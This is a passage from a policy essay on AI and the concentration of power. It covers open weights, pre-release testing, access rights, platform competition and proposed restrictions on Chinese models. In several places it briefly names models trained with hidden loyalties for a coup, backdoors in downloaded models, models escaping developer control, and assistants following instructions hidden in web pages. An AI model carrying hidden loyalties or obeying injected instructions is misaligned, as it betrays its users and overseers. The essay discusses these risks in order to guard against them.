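Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, starts from a similar point. Autocrats today can be only as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and AI would remove that limit. He worries about swarms of armed drones, surveillance that reads everyone's messages, propaganda tailored to each person, and AI advice on strategy. He ranks those who might abuse these tools, starting with the most worrying:

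1. **The Chinese Communist Party**, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. **Democracies with strong AI.** The tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards that keep its army and spies from turning on its own citizens.
3. **Undemocratic countries with large data centres**, which could seize the machines and run the models on them, but could not train better ones.
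4. **AI companies.** They have the chips, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, whom they could manipulate.

Amodei ranks companies last because they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so most of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious. He runs one of these companies and has an interest in that ranking, but his reason is good. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can overrule a company. A chief executive would have to overcome or infiltrate the state, whose forces a president already commands.

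Amodei wants democracies to have many of these tools, within limits, so that they can resist autocracies. He doesn't rely on companies' good character either. Fortune reported that in February he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI, and that he attributed the concentration partly to chance. A supplier's own limits are a weak restraint because the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did after rejecting Anthropic's terms.

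### Bostrom on openness and the race

One possible answer is to give everybody the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research promptly, which goes further than releasing weights. If every developer has the same methods, they differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them can build AI close to the best, and it becomes harder for one small group to keep the benefits for itself.

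The same change makes the race closer. Suppose a new system works but needs six more months to be made safe. A developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead will fall behind. In a close race, any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable also puts its developer at a disadvantage. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the precautions.

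Bostrom also saw that openness could help a small group to win. Imagine one company with 100 researchers and ten groups with 10 each, and suppose that success depends on one last idea. If everyone shares their work, each group's chance is roughly its share of the researchers, so the company has a 50% chance. If everyone works in secret, each has to make all the discoveries alone, and size counts for more. If the chance rises with the square of a group's size, for instance, the company's is:

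100² / (100² + 10 × 10²) = 10,000 / 11,000 ≈ 91%

In this invented case, sharing raises the small groups' combined chance of winning from 9% to 50%. If chips matter more than ideas, openness instead favours those who can buy or control chips, mainly governments and wealthy companies. Bostrom thought they might represent more people than a lucky laboratory would, but whether that is an improvement depends on the government.

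He tentatively concluded that openness about safety methods and goals was good, but that openness about code and science could add to long-term risk by making the race between developers closer. He also noted that a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Meta, for example, has pulled back from releasing its best models.

The race has since become close, even though frontier developers share little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best methods and weights secret, yet any of them that paused for six months would probably fall behind another closed developer. Withholding weights therefore doesn't guarantee time for safety work, although publishing the best weights would leave even less time.

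### How far ahead a leader could be

Chatham House, a British think tank, published an essay in 2024 arguing that concentration of power is a basic risk of AI and that only wider access and use can reduce it. Whether open-weight models would reduce it in time depends on how quickly AI improves. If the leader's ability on some measure doubles every T months, and everyone else can download a model that matches the leader's L months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T).

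| Situation | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| The public is 3 months behind | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| The leader also uses new models privately for 3 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| The leader also has 10 times as many chips | 28 times | 640 times |

A three-month lag is realistic, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was about that far behind closed models in December 2026. But that figure counts only closed models that customers could already use, so the second row may be more accurate. The last row assumes that ten times as many chips run ten times as many copies, and that ten copies do ten times the work of one, which is often too generous.

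Progress could speed up greatly if AI automates AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. That is nine times the usual speed, so a three-month lag would equal 27 months of ordinary progress. The formula also treats the lag as fixed. The lag might shrink if open-weight developers could use equally good automated researchers, since they would speed up too, but it would grow if only the leader had them.

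None of these ratios measures power, because how much a lead matters depends on the task. Suppose the leader's model can complete hacking jobs that would take an expert up to eight days, and the public's model can complete jobs of up to one day. If breaking into an army's network is a five-day job, only the leader can do it. If it is a half-day job, both can, and the leader's extra ability hardly matters. If it would take an expert a month, neither can. Power also depends on more than AI, since a government with loyal police can arrest people whose AI is far better than its own.

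Open release therefore helps most against hacking, because the army and its suppliers could use a downloaded model to defend themselves. It can't give the public a model that a company is still keeping to itself, and someone planning a coup is unlikely to release theirs. It also wouldn't change whose orders an army's robots follow.

Open release could help some would-be rulers. The undemocratic governments in Amodei's third group would no longer have to seize a company's models, because they could download similar ones and run them in their own data centres. A president whose suppliers refused to build an obedient system could have officials fine-tune an open-weight model instead.

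### When many people can cause mass harm

Wide access could also concentrate power indirectly, if it frightened governments into watching everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that we were lucky that nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to make. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban the materials or the science, but the secret would get out, and a few people would destroy cities.

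His hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will eventually give people abilities that make devastation extremely likely under present political conditions. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The conditions are that states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world body can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 of them in a world of 8 billion, and deterring nearly all of them would not be enough.

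To stop every one of them, a state would need to notice the preparations. Bostrom describes one possible system, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculated that covering the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would also be an ideal tool for a dictator. States could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

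If an open-weight model let thousands of people make a pandemic virus, the surveillance needed to stop them might give the state more power over its citizens than any AI company has now. Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true or that such surveillance would be worth its dangers. He suggests safeguards, such as a system that works only if several independent bodies agree. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

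Governments also have narrower measures, which they have been slow to use. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order for DNA containing the 1918 flu sequence. Compulsory screening of such orders would intrude on far fewer people than requiring everyone to wear a camera. Bostrom also recommends starting with specific measures, such as background checks in some laboratories. The fear of surveillance is therefore a reason to withhold a model that would make mass killing easy, but a much weaker reason to withhold one that finds software flaws, which people can repair.

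### Checks that don't require published weights

The Forethought researchers do not recommend publishing the weights of the most powerful models. They want access, information or veto power spread among enough independent people that no small group can act alone.

Rival developers can act as a check because, if several companies have similar models, each can inspect the others' work and help defend against it. The researchers want armies to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers so that hidden loyalties in one supplier's robots would not be enough for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use different companies' AI to design the robots, or one AI company could put hidden loyalties in all of them. Even then, one of three equal suppliers would provide a third of an army's robots, a far larger share than the few soldiers who carried out a successful coup in Ghana, so the other two-thirds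 would have to be ready to resist. More developers would also mean a closer race, with the harm to safety that Bostrom described.

Shared oversight would apply inside each company as well as between companies. Forethought recommends that a company's board, many of its employees, outside auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments get the same access to a model as its chief executive and the head of state. If a model is too dangerous for that, they should at least be able to see records of how the executives use it. Several people would have to approve any project that uses a lot of computing power, and security would have to hold against the company's own leaders. Forethought recommends that models capable of hacking first be used to repair the most important systems and then be shared more widely, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. It also recommends offering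 the public AI that is good at political strategy wherever possible, since giving it to everyone seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Unlike open weights, this kind of access can cover a model that the company has not released. But the company or the government can withdraw that access, and legislators with an account but few chips would still have less access than a chief executive with a data centre.

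Companies can also publish rules for how their models behave, such as refusing to help with a coup or plant a hidden loyalty. Anyone can then criticize the rules and test whether a released model follows them. Deciding how a model should interpret the rules is harder. If it follows what the people who wrote them meant, those people have too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution and suggests testing models on as many strange cases as possible. Published rules also offer little protection against a private version of a model that the company has trained to ignore them, so auditors need to examine the internal models, their training data and the code that produced them.

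Employees are often the first to see abuse, and they are more likely to report it if the law protects them from dismissal and lets them report it outside the company. These protections cost little and don't require releasing model weights. With them, an employee could report an order to plant a hidden loyalty in a model long before an auditor found it. But this works only while people do enough of the work to notice such an order, so governments and companies would have to introduce other checks before AI takes over most of the research. The Forethought researchers accept that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argue for agreeing on them now, before anyone knows who would gain from their absence.

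## Rules for release, access and competition

Most of the checks that Forethought recommends would need new rules. Lawmakers are also considering rules against hacking, expensive app stores and dependence on Chinese models. A rule that helps with one of these problems can make another worse, so readers can compare the rules by whose power each one limits and which misuse it prevents.

| Rule | Whose power it limits | Which misuse it prevents |
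|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers' | Attacks with a model that testers find too dangerous |
| Access for outside researchers | Providers' | None directly, though researchers may find faults before attackers do |
| Notice and appeal before a cut-off | Providers' and governments' | None, and it may slow the response to an attack |
| Interoperability and data portability | Platform owners' | None, and it may give attackers new ways in |
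| Public compute and models | Chip owners' and leading developers' | None directly |
| Limits on Chinese models | Chinese developers' | Spying or sabotage through those models |

Only testing and the limits on Chinese models deal directly with misuse, and both give the state more power.

### Testing before release

By May 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, including evaluations of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with few or no safeguards so that the centre could measure the models' underlying abilities.

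That approach suits open-weight models particularly well. If users can remove a model's refusals, measuring how often it refuses means little, but testing its underlying ability is still relevant. The ability test has to come before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Staged release can allow time for testing. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and British and American agencies tested the model in between. The gap for K3.1 Pro was about two weeks. A law could set a minimum gap for the most capable models, but the delay would prevent misuse only if someone could then stop publication, and neither agency had the power to stop Moonshot.

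Lawmakers also have to decide which models to test. A threshold based on the computing used in training is easy to measure, but better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but a small company might publish a very dangerous model. A threshold based on ability avoids both problems, but someone has to run at least a quick test on every model that might reach it.

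### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers don't have to write the documentation, but this exemption has limits:

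- Anyone must be free to use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict large users or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify.
- The developer may not charge for the model.
- The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

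A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2, the estimate is:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

That is just under the threshold, and training on 4% more text would take K3 over it. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, and assuming 400 trillion useful calculations per second, 10²⁵ calculations would cost about $14 million. The threshold can therefore apply to fairly small companies as well as very large ones.

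Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and order them to withdraw a model. A withdrawal order would work much better against a hosted model than against an open-weight one.

### The American order and the unpublished framework

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study them, and that July it concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect and assess evidence and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now supply some of the evidence NTIA wanted, but the government has not published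 the level of danger at which it would act.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after classified tests of their hacking ability. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

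The order says that nothing in this process authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5, so that clause gave companies little protection against the government blocking a model under other laws. The order's tests don't cover biology, where the case for withholding a dangerous model is strongest.

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. This would briefly restrict the private use that worries Forethought, but only if the company voluntarily submits the model.

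The framework leaves out open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes reviewing it rather pointless, and the White House wants American companies to release more open models. The second reason is plausible, but the first doesn't justify skipping the review. It is a reason to test what a model can do instead of what it refuses to do.

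A lobbyist told Axios that a voluntary American framework was unlikely to bring in Moonshot or Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials said they were considering adding open-weight models later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

Smaller companies disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the exclusion could spare them regulation, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both concerns are hard to check because the framework is secret. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

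### Who could block a release

Several members of Congress want to make AI reviews mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

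| | June order and August framework | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with leading closed models that volunteer | Those with "covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Those that train very large models and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Who could block a model | Nobody, under the order | In most cases the NSA, because developers would have to follow its recommendations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
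| Main limit on that power | Not applicable | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

Anthropic's draft also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and it would let no other federal agency suspend a model. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension would almost certainly not have met this standard. Anthropic would gain a good deal from such a law, but so would its customers, because officials would have to convince a judge before cutting off their access.

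The NSA is better placed to judge secret threats, but it also wants strong models for its own work. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight should be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Those audits would cover some work inside companies that a release test can miss. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

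Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. He prefers the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board review of their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

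### The argument over a "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, opposes any licensing agency. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts his argument with Amodei in August. A DMV is an American state office that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait in similar queues while Chinese developers moved ahead. He accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow, and wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

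Amodei replied that the effect depends on what a regulation requires. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, and that he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small restaurants do.

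Sacks is right that testing costs can favour large firms. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million. An exemption protects the small company until it builds something powerful enough to lose it, which is when the company starts to threaten the leaders. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

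His prediction about queues is weaker, because Gottheimer's bill would let a developer go ahead if the government took too long. A 30-day wait also would not necessarily put American research further behind with each release, as long as the developer's staff could keep using the model. The August framework would restrict that use.

Sacks's most serious point is the danger of a state veto, but rejecting a licensing agency doesn't remove that danger. The government blocked Fable 5 without such an agency. A law with published standards, deadlines and review by a judge could leave officials less freedom to block models than they had in June, though a vague law that let an agency refuse any model it disliked would leave them more.

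### Access to hosted and restricted models

When Midjourney banned a researcher who had criticized it, he had no regulator to appeal to. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want certain data from the largest social networks and search engines apply to a national regulator. If it approves them, the company generally has to provide the data. A similar rule for AI would stop a provider from choosing who examines its systems. The regulator would have to check applicants carefully, because an account with looser filters would be as useful to a criminal as to a researcher.

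Defenders who want a restricted model face a similar problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the talks knew which "trusted partners" would get models early, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Trump's June order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a hospital can't prepare an application if it doesn't know the criteria. The government could publish the security requirements and a deadline for decisions, and give reasons when it refuses. It could still keep recipients' names secret so that attackers wouldn't know which organizations to steal the models from.

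Customers also need protection after they get access. Since July 2020 the EU has required app stores and marketplaces to give a business 30 days' notice and reasons before closing its account, with some exceptions. An AI law could require providers to announce a planned retirement six months ahead, which would give the hospital time to test a replacement on its referral letters. In an emergency, the law could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within a few days. The Fable 5 suspension could still have happened under such a law, but officials would probably have had to defend it long before the eighteenth day.

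### What the Digital Markets Act has changed

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to very large platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof that they have a monopoly. A company normally qualifies if it has either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and also runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

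Since March 2024, gatekeepers have had to allow rival app stores and let developers advertise cheaper offers elsewhere. They must also let other companies' products use their phones' functions on the same terms as their own products (a form of interoperability) and let users move their data to other services (data portability).

The results are mixed. After Apple began asking European iPhone owners to choose a browser, Brave said its daily installations there rose from about 7,500 to 11,000, a useful gain for a small company but no threat to Safari. Epic brought Fortnite back to European iPhones through its own store in August 2024, but Apple introduced a fee of €0.50 for each annual installation of an app beyond the first million. The owner of Setapp, another rival store, closed it in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million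 in April 2025 for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers. As in the American litigation, Apple had to open its platform but kept considerable power through fees and design.

Interoperability can also weaken security. The Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that ask for it, but Signal and Threema declined to connect because they did not want to lower their privacy standards. Apple complained that some of Meta's requests for access to iPhone functions could let Meta read users' messages and see their photos. Apple has a reason to exaggerate, but the risk is real, because if another company's watch displays a message, Apple can no longer guarantee how that company handles it. Regulators can reduce the risk by letting a platform's owner set security requirements, as long as the owner's products have to meet them too.

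### Could similar duties apply to AI providers?

The Act's list of covered services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. By autumn 2025, ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold. The Commission could therefore probably bring a large chatbot under the Act without new legislation.

Portability would be of limited help to customers. A provider could hand over a hospital's chat records, instructions and fine-tuning examples, but handing over the fine-tuned model would reveal its weights. Connecting to a new model is often easy already, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. Most of the work of switching, as DoorDash's experience suggests, is adjusting and retesting the system around the model.

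Gatekeepers also must not use their business customers' private data to compete with them. The same rule would make sense for AI providers. Anthropic has sold models to the maker of Cursor while offering a rival coding tool, so it could in principle learn from Cursor's requests what programmers want. A ban would limit that power without making any attack easier, although outsiders would find it hard to check whether providers were complying.

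AI providers need access to other companies' platforms too. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from its business service, which favoured Meta AI. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in Italy. In the US, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google could not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. A ban on exclusive deals carries little security risk, because a phone maker can still reject an unsafe assistant.

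Requiring phone manufacturers to let every AI assistant control a phone would be risky, because an assistant that reads messages and operates apps can follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page. The phone's owner should be able to choose the assistant, but the manufacturer has good reason to require confirmation before the assistant sends money or deletes files.

### Public compute and publicly funded models

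Competition rules can stop Google from excluding a new developer, but they don't provide chips, which governments can help supply. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a programme that gives researchers computing time, and in 2025 it joined Nvidia in promising $152 million in money and equipment for open models from the Allen Institute. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights, training data and code.

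Many governments could afford the final training run of a capable model, which costs $14 million for 10²⁵ calculations. Failed experiments, skilled staff and practice environments cost much more, and the government would have to pay again for each new model. A public model would probably be less capable than the leading models, but it could still do routine work such as summarizing referral letters, and researchers could study its training data.

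Public funding limits the power of chip owners and private developers, but it gives some power to whoever allocates the computing time. An independent panel with published criteria would make it harder for a minister to reward friendly institutions. A publicly funded open model needs the same safety tests as any other.

### The House recommendations on Chinese models

The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor want to combine public support for American models with restrictions on Chinese ones. Their November report has 12 recommendations, which Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, describes in some detail. They include:

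- banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work
- removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them
- standards for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- a channel for sharing intelligence on AI threats, and an independent board to investigate serious incidents
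- tougher action against unauthorized distillation, and closer scrutiny of American sales of training data to Chinese developers

The committees also propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint. That access could matter as much as the computing power, because the large closed providers generally forbid customers to use their models to train rivals. If Congress made access compulsory, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let competitors use their models for training.

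With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model. A bill of materials doesn't restrict anyone's choice, and it would help a company find every copy of a faulty model.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and a downloaded model takes no updates from its maker unless the user installs them. A downloaded model could still contain a backdoor that current methods might not find.

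The committees did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a data leak at any of the three companies. Uren found their account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and thought companies should take precautions with every model. DoorDash, for example, treats a model's proposed actions as untrusted.

A general ban would also raise free-speech problems. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the First Amendment might protect models that are freely available online, according to Outlook India. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Whether weights are protected is less clear, since people don't write or read them.

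The government could cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership. But the Court relied heavily on the data TikTok collected about Americans, and a copy of K3 on an American server need not send Moonshot anything. The argument would be stronger against Moonshot's own service.

Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security preferred purchasing rules and the publication of security findings. Governments have wide freedom to choose what they buy. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act relies on purchasing and use rules. It would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

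Restrictions on private companies would also protect closed American providers from competition. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee acknowledged that Chinese models offer an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers". Their November report found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Amazon has since released Ergo, but it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

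Brookings argues that bans on Chinese AI models reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which left buyers with higher prices and less choice. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, said the US must lead in open-source as well as closed models. If Congress restricted private use of Chinese models before a comparable American open-weight model existed, companies such as Airbnb would have to use a weaker one or go back to renting a closed model.
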